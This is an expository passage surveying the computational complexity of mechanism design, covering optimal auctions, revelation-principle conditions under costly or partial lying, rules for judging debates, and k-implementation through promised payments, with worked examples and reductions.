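The proof starts with one buyer and m items, each of which the buyer values at either a or a + 1. Liu and colleagues choose the probabilities so that selling all the items together earns the same at a price of ma as at ma + 1. Every type of buyer buys at the lower price, and only the type that values every item at a refuses the higher one.

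The proof then adds a few intermediate values with tiny probabilities, all close to a + 1/m. If a buyer has only intermediate values, their total is very close to ma + 1, and small differences between the values determine whether the buyer accepts the higher price. Which price earns more therefore depends on how many combinations of these values reach ma + 1, and this number is #P-hard to compute. Most of the proof shows that no other mechanism, with or without lotteries, beats the better of the two prices, so the problem is hard even though its solution is a single price.

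With two items, each buyer has few types, but the number of combinations of reports grows exponentially with the number of buyers. A compressed linear programme still solves the problem in polynomial time under the Bayes-Nash standard, because only averages over the other buyers' reports matter, but the problem is #P-hard under the dominant-strategy standard. By contrast, both standards led to the same classification in Conitzer and Sandholm's theorems.

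The three researchers devised the methods and key steps for the two-value auction and the one-buyer theorem, and GPT-6 Pro, an AI model, wrote out the detailed proofs.

### How much revenue do simple auctions lose?

A seller who cannot find the best auction can use a simple one instead. In *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026) study a single buyer whose values for the items are independent and who values a set of items at the sum of those values. They prove that the best auction earns at most 2.5 times as much as the better of two simple methods, selling every item separately or selling only the full set. The seller can therefore get at least 40 percent of the best revenue without using lotteries. The previous guarantee was a factor of 5.2. They also construct a case where the factor is 2.19, so the guarantee cannot be lowered beyond that.

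For items with identical distributions, the factor is at most 2.15. With just two such items, selling them separately is always enough to earn at least 78 percent of the best revenue, and Giannakopoulos and Hahn show that this bound is exact.

The seller needs to consider both selling the items separately and selling them only as a full set. With m items whose value distributions differ, selling only the full set can earn little more than 1/m of the best revenue, and the worst-case loss from selling separately grows with the logarithm of m. These guarantees also assume that the seller knows the best price for the full set, which is #P-hard to compute exactly.

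### Where lotteries still make the difference

Lotteries remove the hardness in the setting of Loiseau and colleagues, where an item's value to one bidder can depend on what another knows. The input lists every bidder's value for every combination of private information, so a linear programme can find the best randomised mechanism in polynomial time. If Alice and Bob both want a country house, tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it gives neither a reason to lie and guarantees at least half of the highest value on average.

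The deterministic problem is easy with two bidders because Bob wins whenever Alice does not. Each truthfulness condition then has the form "if Alice wins in this cell, she also wins in that one", and an algorithm only has to follow chains of these implications. With more bidders, knowing that Alice loses does not determine who wins.

Loiseau and colleagues use this choice to encode a logic puzzle in an auction with four bidders. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that exactly one term in each three-term clause is true. For each variable, they build a ring of cells in which the winner in one cell determines the winners in all the others, so the ring has only two possible settings. For each clause, three rings cross in one cell, and the winner there determines which term is true. If the puzzle has no solution, every truthful deterministic mechanism must somewhere choose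 a bidder whose value is far below the highest, so even a rough approximation is NP-hard. The case of three bidders is open.

### The all-or-nothing choice and the compact input

The menu with the ticket for 2.5 shows how these two sources of hardness differ. With two items there are only four types, and the linear programme has to find two probabilities and a payment for each type, which makes 12 unknowns.

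Suppose first that the seller may not use lotteries. The ticket must then either exclude the second item or include it. If the ticket excludes it, the seller can offer the first item for 2 and both for 4, and the four types pay 0, 2, 4 and 4, for a total of 10. If the ticket includes it, the ticket is the full set, which the (2, 1) type will buy for at most 3, so the types pay 0, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 9. No other deterministic menu raises more than 10, so average revenue falls from 2.625 to 2.5. The seller also has to search among all-or-nothing choices, which can be hard even with a full list of types, as Conitzer and Sandholm's theorems and the auction with four bidders show.

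If the seller can use lotteries, it no longer has to make all-or-nothing choices, but adding 28 more items increases its unknowns from 12 to 33 billion. Listing every type in the input would make the linear programme polynomial in the input's length, but only because the input would then have more than a billion entries, and the seller would have no less work to do.

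## What if lying is costly or only some lies are possible?

So far, any agent could claim to be any type at no cost, but real agents are often more limited. A trader in an online marketplace, for example, can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. Economists call this partial verification, where some lies are impossible and the rest are free. In the more general model of signalling costs, an agent of type a incurs a cost c(a, b) to pass for type b. Telling the truth costs nothing, and an impossible lie has an infinite cost. A student who learns tricks for guessing on a test, for instance, spends effort to get a better score.

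Limits on lying give the organiser a way to tell agents apart. But they also invalidate the revelation principle, which allowed the organiser to consider only truthful mechanisms, so good rules are harder to find.

### A mechanism that works because an agent lies

Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives a small example. Pam wants to sell Beth a crate of produce. Only Pam knows its quality, and she can use dyes and scents to change how it looks, at these costs:

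| True quality | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fresh** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Decent** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rotten** | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A sale is worth 20 to Pam whatever the crate's quality. Beth wants to accept fresh and decent crates and reject rotten ones. If she accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and gain 10 overall.

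Beth should accept only crates that look fresh. Pam then spends 10 to make a decent crate look fresh but leaves a rotten one alone, because making it look fresh would cost 30. Beth gets exactly the crates she wants, although Pam lies about the decent ones. Without payments, no truthful mechanism can do this, since it would have to accept crates that look decent.

The proof of the revelation principle used an interface that plays each agent's equilibrium action for it. Here, the interface would treat a crate that looks decent as if it looked fresh. Pam could then lie to get a rotten crate accepted at a cost of 10 instead of 30.

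The principle can also fail when every lie is either free or impossible. Suppose there are low, middle and high types, and each can lie only by claiming to be the next type up. An organiser who wants to accept the middle and high types should accept only those who claim to be high. The middle type will lie and get in, while the low type cannot. For the middle type to get in by telling the truth, the organiser would have to accept claims to be middle, and then the low type would get in too.

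### When does the revelation principle survive?

When only some lies are possible (partial verification) and there are no payments, the revelation principle holds exactly when the possible lies are transitive, meaning that if type a can pass for type b and b can pass for c, then a can pass for c. Green and Laffont gave this condition in 1986. Arrival times meet it, because anyone who can pretend to be an hour late can also pretend to be two hours late.

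In 2011, Lan Yu found the corresponding condition for mechanisms with payments. If a group of types can all reach one another through chains of possible lies, every type in the group must have the same set of possible reports.

Kephart, extending work he published with Conitzer in 2016, gives exact conditions for costly lies. They depend on what must stay the same when the organiser replaces a mechanism with a truthful one. Each condition must hold for all types a, b and x, where a and b differ:

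| What may change | The principle holds exactly when |
| --- | --- |
| payments and agents' utilities | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x), or no chain of possible lies leads from b to a |
| payments only | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x) |
| utilities only | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) whenever b can pass for x |
| neither | every lie is free or impossible, and the possible lies are transitive |

The inequality in the first two rows means that lying directly never costs more than going through another type. To see why this is enough, suppose type b used to pass for x. The organiser can let b tell the truth and charge it c(b, x), the cost it now avoids. Type a could then claim to be b, which would cost it c(a, b) + c(b, x). By the inequality, this is at least c(a, x), the cost of passing for x before. Since a did not want to pass for x at that cost, it has no reason to claim to be b.

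Pam's costs violate the inequality, since 30 is more than 10 + 10. Beth could still get honest behaviour by charging Pam 10 for a crate that looks decent, because passing off a rotten crate as decent would then cost Pam 20, which is as much as the sale is worth. But this charge works only for some sale values. Suppose a sale is worth 12 to Pam if the crate is decent and 28 if it is rotten. Accepting only crates that look fresh still works, but a truthful mechanism would have to pay Pam at least 18 more for admitting that a crate is rotten than for selling a decent one. She would then claim that her decent crates were rotten, because that lie costs her nothing and the extra payment is more than the 12 she gains from a sale.

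The exception in the first row applies when the organiser can reward honesty without attracting other liars. Kephart's example is a city that stocks a food bank in each of four districts, where residents "lie" by travelling to another district's bank. The city wants North to get fibre and West to get protein, but North's residents value protein at 9 and fibre at 1, and travelling to West costs them only 2. The city can keep them in North by paying 6 to everyone who uses North's bank. Nobody from another district can reach North, so the payment attracts no one else. With the right food in the other districts, this truthful mechanism achieves the city's highest conceivable score, 40.

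If the city also wants all residents to be equally well off, it can no longer favour North in this way. The best truthful mechanism then scores 30, but the city can score 35 by relying on travel. It offers protein and a payment of 2 at South's bank, which West's residents can reach for 2. The trip would cost North's residents 8, so they stay at home.

### Recognising which outcomes are possible

Suppose the organiser has decided which outcome each type should get and wants to know whether some mechanism achieves this. When every type can tell any lie without penalty, the revelation principle makes the question easy, because the organiser only has to check whether any type would gain by lying. Under partial verification, where each type can tell only some lies, a plan that fails this test may still be achievable by a mechanism in which some types lie. *Alternatives to truthfulness are hard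 to recognize* (Vincenzo Auletta and colleagues, 2011) shows that deciding whether a suitable mechanism exists is then NP-complete, with or without payments, even if there are only two outcomes.

Kephart and Conitzer (2015), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, extended this result to costly lies and classified 16 versions of the problem. Eleven are NP-complete and five are solvable in polynomial time. In all five, every type must get a different outcome, and the organiser can work out in advance how much utility each type should get.

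In their example of an easy case, Santa Claus has a gift for each of three children but does not know which child lives in which house. He sees only the food each child has left out. Johnny can make cookies or gingerbread, Molly can make coffee or cookies, and Timmy can make coffee, eggnog or gingerbread. Johnny and Molly like Timmy's gift best, then Molly's, then Johnny's. Timmy likes Johnny's best, then his own, then Molly's. Everyone likes coal least.

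For each food, Santa can list the gifts that would not tempt any child who can make it away from their own gift:

| Food | Who can make it | Safe gifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| coffee | Molly, Timmy | Molly's, coal |
| cookies | Johnny, Molly | Johnny's, coal |
| eggnog | Timmy | Timmy's, Molly's, coal |
| gingerbread | Johnny, Timmy | coal |

He then has to match each child's gift to a food that the child can make and for which the gift is safe. The only solution is to give Molly's gift for coffee, Johnny's for cookies, Timmy's for eggnog and coal for gingerbread. Standard network-flow algorithms find such matchings quickly, even with thousands of children.

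The problem is harder with only two outcomes because many types should then get the same outcome. One report can serve several of those types, and each type may have several reports to choose from. The organiser has to find a combination of reports that serves every type, which is no longer a simple matching problem.

### Finding the best mechanism when everyone wants the same thing

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) lets the organiser choose the outcomes as well. It focuses on settings such as university admissions, where all applicants have the same preferences but the organiser wants to treat them differently. If every lie were possible, all applicants would claim to be the type that gets the best outcome, and the organiser could not tell them apart.

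Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best mechanism is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even with one agent, two outcomes and a utility function that all types share. Their result also covers randomised mechanisms, which Conitzer and Sandholm's original hardness results do not.

The proof again translates MINSAT (satisfying as few clauses as possible), with the same clauses as in the shop example: "x or y", "x" and "not-x or y". The two outcomes are accept and reject, and every type prefers to be accepted. Each type can report itself and the following:

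| Type | Other possible reports | Organiser's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| variable x | "x true", "x false" | 4 if rejected |
| variable y | "y true", "y false" | 4 if rejected |
| clause "x or y" | "x true", "y true", both variables | 1 if accepted |
| clause "x" | "x true", both variables | 1 if accepted |
| clause "not-x or y" | "x false", "y true", both variables | 1 if accepted |
| "x true", "x false", "y true", "y false" | none | 0 |

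The organiser must accept both variable types, since rejecting one costs more than accepting all three clause types. If it accepted the report "variable x", every clause type would make that report too, so it does better to accept either "x true" or "x false" and let the variable type lie. The same goes for y, so the organiser in effect assigns true or false to each variable. A clause type is accepted exactly when it can report one of the accepted values, that is, when the assignment satisfies the clause. The organiser's cost is therefore the number of satisfied clauses. Here it is best to accept "x false" and "y false", at a cost of 1.

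Lotteries do not help. If the organiser accepted each variable type with probability only 0.9, it would lose an expected 0.4 on each of them and gain at most 0.1 on each of the three clause types. In general, a linear programme can find the best lotteries once the organiser knows which report each type will make. The revelation principle lets the organiser assume that every type reports the truth, but where the principle fails, the organiser has to search through the possible patterns of lies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of types.

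When the possible lies are transitive, the organiser can again consider only truthful mechanisms. If all types also have the same preferences, Zhang and colleagues can find the best *deterministic* mechanism in polynomial time. Truthfulness then only requires that each type gets an outcome at least as good as that of any type it can pass for. They turn this into a minimum-cut problem, which is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal disconnects one end of a network from the other. Each type has a chain of links, one for each outcome, and a link's weight is the organiser's loss from giving that outcome to that type. Links of infinite weight between the chains rule out any cut that would give some type a reason to lie. The minimum cut therefore gives each type's outcome in the best mechanism.

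This method requires all types to rank the outcomes the same way. If their rankings differ, finding the best deterministic truthful mechanism is NP-hard, even with three outcomes and single-peaked preferences, the kind that make the median rule truthful. The best randomised truthful mechanism is still easy to find with a linear programme.

Even when all types have the same preferences, a lottery can be far better than any deterministic mechanism. Suppose two types can pass for each other, and three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to both. The organiser needs to give the outcome worth 2 to the first type and must never give it to the second. A deterministic mechanism must give both types the same outcome, so it fails. A lottery can succeed by giving the second type an even chance of the outcomes worth 1 and 3, which is also worth 2 on average. Zhang and colleagues show that lotteries have no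 advantage if the organiser's cost is a convex function of the agent's utility, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. For other costs, they find the best lotteries by running the minimum-cut method on a convex version of the costs, which is faster than solving the linear programme.

### Can the organiser leave the hard work to the agents?

The revelation principle also assumes that agents can work out their best actions. In *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) question this assumption in a setting where every lie is possible and free. They construct a family of problems where a non-truthful mechanism is easier to run than the best truthful one and may also lead to higher welfare.

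The construction uses the independent-set problem. Given a network, the organiser must choose a set of k points. Agent 1 has one possible type for each such set, which is its favourite, and one more type that can be called open-minded. All types are equally likely. Agent 2 has nothing to report. Their utilities are:

| Chosen set | Agent 1, if this set is its favourite | Agent 1, if another set is its favourite | Agent 1, if open-minded | Agent 2 |
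| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| has no links (independent) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| has a link | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If agent 1 reports a favourite, the organiser should choose it. The open-minded type is harder. Welfare would be 2 if the organiser chose a set with a link and 1 if it chose an independent set. But the open-minded agent would get 0 from a set with a link, and could get 1 by naming an independent set as its favourite. The best truthful mechanism must therefore give this type an independent set if there is one, so the organiser has to solve an NP-complete problem to run the mechanism.

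Suppose the organiser instead gives the open-minded type any set with a link, which is easy to find. To gain from lying, agent 1 has to find an independent set itself. If it succeeds, welfare is 1, the same as under the best truthful mechanism, and if it fails, welfare is 2. The organiser therefore avoids the hard computation and never does worse than with that mechanism. Conitzer also notes that taking part is still safe for an agent who tells the truth, since it never gets less than 0.

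This is consistent with the revelation principle, which applies only to agents who can find their best lie. But the extra welfare depends entirely on the agent failing to find it. An agent with good software may find an independent set in most networks that come up, and then the organiser still saves itself the computation but gains no welfare.

Mistakes also do unusually little harm in this construction. If the open-minded agent names a set that has a link, welfare is still 2. In other settings, an agent who looks for a good lie and finds a bad one could harm everyone, and the organiser would have to predict such mistakes. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof also excludes payments and lotteries, and Conitzer leaves open whether the result extends to mechanisms that use them.

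### Choosing the winner of a debate

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who must choose between two better-informed agents, each of whom only wants to win. The arguments each agent can make depend on the true state of the world, which the judge does not know. The judge announces a rule in advance that gives each agent's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. Heckett and Conitzer present their work as part of a broader effort to keep AI systems safe by having two of them debate in front of a human judge.

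In their example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually come with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must submit four historical cases that the politician can check. The politician knows that 32 cases support one side and 8 support the other, but not which side has the 32. Both economists can find four cases, so the politician learns nothing from the fact that each of them did.

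The politician can still learn something by asking for cases with an irrelevant feature, such as a country name with seven letters. The economist with 32 cases has more to choose from, so is more likely to have some that qualify. The rule therefore favors the economist the politician wants to win.

When the input lists all scenarios and arguments, calculating how often a given rule picks the wrong winner takes polynomial time. But deciding whether there is a rule under which the right agent always wins is NP-complete. This holds whether or not the agents know which arguments their opponent has, and even though the rule may use chance.

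Heckett and Conitzer prove this by translating the problem of satisfying a logical formula into a debate with two kinds of scenario:

- **For each variable x**, there is a scenario where agent 1 should win. Agent 1 can argue "x is true" or "x is false". Agent 2 can name any clause and argue "x satisfies this clause".
- **For each clause**, there is a scenario where agent 2 should win. Agent 2 can argue that any one of the clause's variables satisfies it. Agent 1 can give any of these variables the value that does *not* satisfy the clause.

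Under a perfect rule, the agent who should win must have an argument that beats everything the opponent can say. In the scenario for each variable, agent 1's winning argument gives that variable a value. In the scenario for each clause, agent 2 has a winning argument such as "x satisfies this clause", which must beat agent 1's claim that x has the value that doesn't satisfy it. Agent 1 can't also win with that claim in the scenario for x, because then each of the two arguments would have to beat the other. So x must have the value that satisfies the clause, and the assignment satisfies every clause. Conversely, any satisfying assignment yields a perfect rule.

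A judge who accepts a small risk of error can often avoid this difficulty. The politician could randomly rank all possible four-case submissions, separately for each economist, and choose the economist whose submission ranks higher. The economist with 32 cases has 35,960 possible submissions, and the one with 8 has 70. The wrong economist therefore wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2 percent. Neither economist needs to know what the other could submit.

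If they do know, the politician can do better by randomly marking about 0.45 percent of the possible submissions and randomly choosing, in advance, which one wins in each pair of marked submissions. A marked submission always beats an unmarked one. The economist with 32 cases will have about 162 marked submissions on average, and the other will usually have none. Even if the other has one or two, the first almost certainly has a submission that beats them all. Heckett and Conitzer show that the risk of error can be as low as 0.0035 percent.

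Writing such a rule in full would take a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe large debates concisely and whether agents would respond well to a rule in compressed form.

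## How hard is it to steer a game by promising payments when its rules are fixed?

Many people who want to influence a game cannot change its rules. A network manager has to work with the protocols that the machines already use, and a broker cannot control how an auction house sells its goods. They can still offer money. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an organiser whose only power is that the players trust it to keep its word. It can promise to pay players certain non-negative amounts if they play certain combinations of strategies, but it cannot forbid a strategy, set taxes or otherwise change the payoffs.

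Most of this work assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs and that the organiser sees which strategies the players choose. Players don't report their types, so the organiser doesn't have to give them a reason to report truthfully. Finding the cheapest promises is still NP-hard, even with two players.

Monderer and Tennenholtz begin with two agents who each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. If both choose the same one, it runs at half speed. Agent 1's payoff comes first:

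| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The organiser wants the two agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast one, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider, whether agent 2 uses the fast one (13 against 4) or the slow one (6 against 2). Agent 2 does better with the slow provider, whether agent 1 uses the fast one (4 against 3) or the slow one (12 against 6). So agent 1 uses the fast provider and agent 2 uses the slow one, and the organiser pays nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

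### What counts as the cost?

One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid dominated strategies. This is easier for players than reaching an equilibrium, because they need not guess what the others will do or settle on one of several equilibria.

Let Uᵢ(x) be player i's payoff when the players choose the combination x, and let Vᵢ(x) ≥ 0 be the payment that the organiser promises player i for that combination. The players then face a game with payoffs Uᵢ + Vᵢ. Write X*(V) for the combinations in which every player uses an undominated strategy of this new game. The promises implement a desired set O if X*(V) lies inside O. Their cost is

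max Σᵢ Vᵢ(x), taken over all x in X*(V).

The cost of a set of promises is the most that the organiser might have to pay if no player uses a dominated strategy. Promises for combinations that include a dominated strategy are therefore free, however large they are. A k-implementation is a set of promises that implements O at a cost of at most k.

An implementation is exact if X*(V) equals O, so that every desired strategy stays undominated. A non-exact implementation may remove some of the desired strategies along with the undesired ones. The difference can matter even in a tiny game:

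| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the organiser wants the row player to choose up and does not mind what the column player does. An exact implementation must leave both left and right as choices the column player might make. The organiser has to promise the row player 1 for (up, right), because down would otherwise be better against right. The organiser may have to pay that 1, so the exact cost is 1.

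A non-exact implementation costs nothing. The organiser makes the same promise to the row player and also promises a payment of 1 to the column player for (down, left). Left now dominates right and up dominates down, so the players choose (up, left), where the organiser owes nothing.

### Why a Nash equilibrium costs nothing

If the organiser wants one particular combination z, Monderer and Tennenholtz give an exact formula for the cost, provided that every player has at least two strategies:

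k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Here z₋ᵢ is what the players other than i do in z. Each term is the most that player i could gain by deviating from z while the others stick to it.

The organiser has to make zᵢ dominant for every player i. If the others play z₋ᵢ, it must pay player i whatever i could gain by deviating. If the others play anything else, it can promise player i as much as necessary without having to pay, because the others will play z₋ᵢ once their own parts of z are dominant.

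In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone, so every term is zero and the organiser can implement the equilibrium for free. In any other combination, at least one player would gain by deviating alone, so the cost is positive.

The organiser also has to place small promises carefully. Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues (2022), in the full version of *Game Implementation*, give a three-by-two example where moving one promise to a combination that nobody plays cuts the cost from 1.1 to 1. The following game works in the same way:

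| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The organiser wants the outcome (top, left). It promises the row player a payment of 1 at (top, left), to match the payoff from middle against left, and a payment of 1 at (top, right), to match the payoff from bottom against right. Top then pays 2 against left and 3 against right, so it dominates both other rows.

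The column player is indifferent between the outcomes, so they need a reason to prefer left. If the organiser promises them 0.1 for (top, left), left becomes dominant, but the organiser pays 1.1 in total. If the organiser promises the 0.1 for (middle, left) instead, left is still never worse than right and sometimes better. The row player never chooses middle, so the organiser never has to pay the 0.1 and pays only 1 in total, which matches the formula.

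### What promises can and cannot do

An organiser may find it worthwhile to pay. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, extend the Prisoner's Dilemma to two members of Al Capone's gang who face up to four years in prison. Payoffs are the years that each man saves:

- If both stay silent, each saves 3.
- If one testifies against the other, he saves 4 and his silent partner saves 0.
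- If both testify, each saves 1.
- If either makes a full confession, both save 0.

Without outside influence, both men testify. Capone promises each man money worth one year if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a man who stays silent while his partner testifies. If his partner stays silent, a man now gets 4 whether he stays silent or testifies. If his partner testifies, he gets 2 by staying silent and only 1 by testifying, so both men stay silent. Capone pays money worth two years in total, and the gang saves six years instead of two.

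The police can use promises too, and they end up owing nothing. Mutual confession is already an equilibrium, because a man whose partner confesses saves no years whatever he does. The police promise a man who confesses two years off his sentence if his partner testifies. If his partner stays silent, they promise him freedom and a share of the loot worth another year. Confessing is now worth 5 years if his partner stays silent and 2 if his partner testifies, while testifying is worth 4 and 1. Both men confess and serve the full four years, and the police owe them nothing because neither man's partner testified or stayed silent. The total time in prison rises from six years to eight, so promises that never come due can also leave the players worse off.

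The organiser can also use promises to bring about a random outcome. In the congestion game, agent 2 might object that agent 1 always gets the fast provider. The organiser could toss a coin, privately tell one agent to use the fast provider and the other to use the slow one, and promise a large sum to any agent who obeys when the other does not. Obeying is then dominant, so both agents obey, each has an expected payoff of (6 + 4)/2 = 5, and the organiser again pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this works for every correlated equilibrium, a random plan in which each player wants to follow a private recommendation if the others follow theirs.

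This depends on the players acting separately and without mistakes. With the original promises in the congestion game, the agents could agree to both use the fast provider. They would get 13 + 3 = 16 in total instead of 10, at the organiser's expense, and could share the gain. A faulty machine could also trigger a payment that the organiser did not expect to make. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave both problems to later work.

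Private information is a greater obstacle, since it can make an outcome impossible to implement however much the organiser offers. In one of their examples, player 1 chooses between up and down in one of two situations. In the first, up pays 0 and down pays 7, and the organiser wants the player to choose up. In the second, up pays 5 and down pays 4, and the organiser wants down. Only the player knows which situation has arisen, so the organiser must promise the same payments in both. The promised payment for up would have to be at least 7 more than the one for down to work in the first situation and at least 1 less to work in the second, so no promise can work in both.

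But in some auctions with private values, an outsider can steer bidders with promises and end up paying nothing. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction of 30 goods, a truthful bidder has to report values for more than a billion bundles. The auction also has equilibria in which all bidders report values only for a limited family of bundles. An outsider who wants such an equilibrium can promise a large payment to any bidder who reports only on that family when another bidder does not. This costs the outsider nothing, provided the auction never gives bidders goods that add nothing to their reported value.

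### Which strategies should survive?

An organiser who would accept any combination in a set never pays more than the cheapest single combination in it would cost, and sometimes pays less. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Bringing about any single combination costs 2, because the loser would gain 2 by switching. If the players could also walk away and lose 1 for certain, an organiser who only wanted them to keep playing would pay nothing.

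A set, however, gives the organiser a choice, which makes the problem hard. Chen and colleagues (2023), in the published version of *Game Implementation*, describe the sets that cost nothing. Suppose each player i has a set Pᵢ of permitted strategies. These sets form a "promise-Nash equilibrium" if, for every player i and every strategy x outside Pᵢ, some single strategy in Pᵢ does at least as well as x against everything the others are permitted to do. If each player has only one permitted strategy, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

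Chen and colleagues suggest interpreting the permitted strategies as the moral ones. Morality is then self-enforcing, without anyone having to pay, exactly when the moral strategies form a promise-Nash equilibrium.

The organiser can quickly test whether a given set can stay in play for free by comparing each outside strategy with each permitted one. A set that fails may still contain a smaller set that passes. In the game with up and down, the set of up with either left or right fails because down is better than up against right. Removing right leaves the smaller set (up, left), which passes, so the organiser can still secure up without paying. The number of smaller sets to consider grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

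### A wrong proof and its replacements

Monderer and Tennenholtz stated in 2004 that finding the cheapest implementation of a set is NP-hard. Their proof translated logical formulas into two-player games meant to have a 2-implementation exactly when the formula was satisfiable. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design by Creditability* (2007), found that some unsatisfiable formulas also produce games with a 2-implementation, so the proof fails. In their 2011 article, Eidenbenz and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to repair the proof. They proved hardness for a different measure of cost, the average payment when each player picks an undominated strategy at random.

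The 2004 paper also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for exact implementation. The algorithm offers a player the same payment in every desired combination and raises it until only the desired strategies are undominated. Eidenbenz and colleagues showed that the result can be more expensive than necessary. A uniform payment wastes money if, for example, player 1 needs an extra 1 in one desired combination and player 2 needs an extra 1 in a different one. The algorithm then pays both players in every desired combination, at a cost of 2, while payments set separately for each combination would never cost more than 1.

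The first correct hardness proof for the original problem came from Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016), in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*. They translate 3-SAT into a game with six players and a budget close to zero:

- **Players 5 and 6** each name a variable. Player 5 gets 1 for naming the same variable as player 6, and player 6 gets 1 for naming the one after player 5's, in a circle. If any variable stays in play, this chase keeps all the others in play too, because removing one would cost about 1.
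- **Player 1** names a term, such as x or not-x, and gets 1 if player 6 names the same variable. A tiny payment is enough to remove either x or not-x, but the organiser cannot afford to remove both. A removed term counts as true.
- **Players 2 and 3** each get 1 for copying player 1, or 0.1 for a safe strategy.
- **Player 4** can name a clause, which pays 1 if the first three players name its three terms in order, or choose a safe strategy for 0.1.

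The organiser wants player 4 to play safe. It would have to promise player 4 at least 0.9 in any case where naming a clause pays 1, and it can afford this only if the case never arises. So at least one term of every clause must be out of play for one of the first three players. Terms that are out of play count as true, so this is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the problem is hard for two players, but their proof assumes that players avoid any strategy dominated by a mixture of others. For example, a strategy that pays 1 in each of two cases is not dominated by one that pays 3 and 0, or by one that pays 0 and 3. But it is dominated by a fair coin toss between those two, which pays 1.5 on average in either case.

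Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for two players with ordinary dominance and a budget of zero. According to the abstract of the 2007 paper, an organiser can decide efficiently whether it can implement given combinations for free. Given the hardness result, this can't be true of every desired set unless P = NP. It is true of a single combination, where the organiser only has to check for a Nash equilibrium, and of a set in which every combination must survive.

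### The Exact Cover reduction

Chen and colleagues start from an NP-complete problem called Exact Cover. Their version has as many sets as elements. Each set has three elements, and each element belongs to three sets. The problem is to decide whether one can choose sets so that every element is in exactly one chosen set.

For example, take elements 1 to 6 and the sets

A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6}, C = {1, 2, 4}, D = {3, 5, 6}, E = {1, 3, 5}, F = {2, 4, 6}.

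A and B together form an exact cover.

In the corresponding game, both players have the same strategies. Each element is an undesired strategy. Each desired strategy pairs an element with a set that contains it, such as "1 via A". With six elements, each player has six undesired and 18 desired strategies.

Player 1 gets 2 for playing the undesired strategy 1 if player 2 covers element 1 with any set. It gets 1 if player 2 covers a different element with a set that contains 1. The desired strategy "1 via A" pays the same, but only when player 2 uses set A. These are some of player 1's payoffs:

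| Player 1 plays | against 1 via A | against 1 via C | against 1 via E | against 2 via A | against 2 via C | against 2 via F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** (undesired) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **1 via A** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **1 via C** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **1 via E** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To remove the undesired strategy 1, the organiser must make a desired strategy dominate it. Suppose it chooses "1 via A". Its payoff is 2 lower than strategy 1's against "1 via C" and "1 via E", and 1 lower against "2 via C". The organiser must promise to pay these differences, and with a budget of zero it can do so only if player 2 never plays those three strategies. So if the organiser chooses A for element 1, player 2 must not use C or E to cover any element.

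Element 2 must then also use A, because C is no longer available and F causes a new conflict. Against "1 via A", which player 2 actually plays, the undesired strategy 2 pays 1 and "2 via F" pays 0, so the organiser would have to pay the difference. The same reasoning applies to element 3. Sets C, D, E and F all share an element with A, so only B is left for elements 4, 5 and 6.

Player 2's payoffs prevent the organiser from leaving any element out. Player 2 gets 1 for naming the element after the one that player 1 covers, with 1 following 6. If player 1 plays "1 via A", player 2 has an incentive to play the undesired strategy 2, and only a strategy that covers element 2 can replace it at no cost. Player 1 then needs a strategy for element 2, because the undesired strategy 2 gives player 1 a payoff of 2. The same reasoning applies to element 3 and each element after it. Every element must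 therefore be covered, and the surviving strategies form an exact cover.

Conversely, the organiser can use an exact cover to decide which promises to make. The organiser promises each player large sums for playing the chosen strategies when the other player plays an unchosen one. These promises remove both players' unchosen strategies, so the organiser never has to pay.

The payoffs in this game are small, with none larger than 2. The organiser can easily work out the payments once it knows which desired strategy is to replace each undesired one. The hard part is choosing replacements that are compatible with one another. With 60 elements and three sets for each, there are 3⁶⁰ possible combinations, which is more than 10²⁸.

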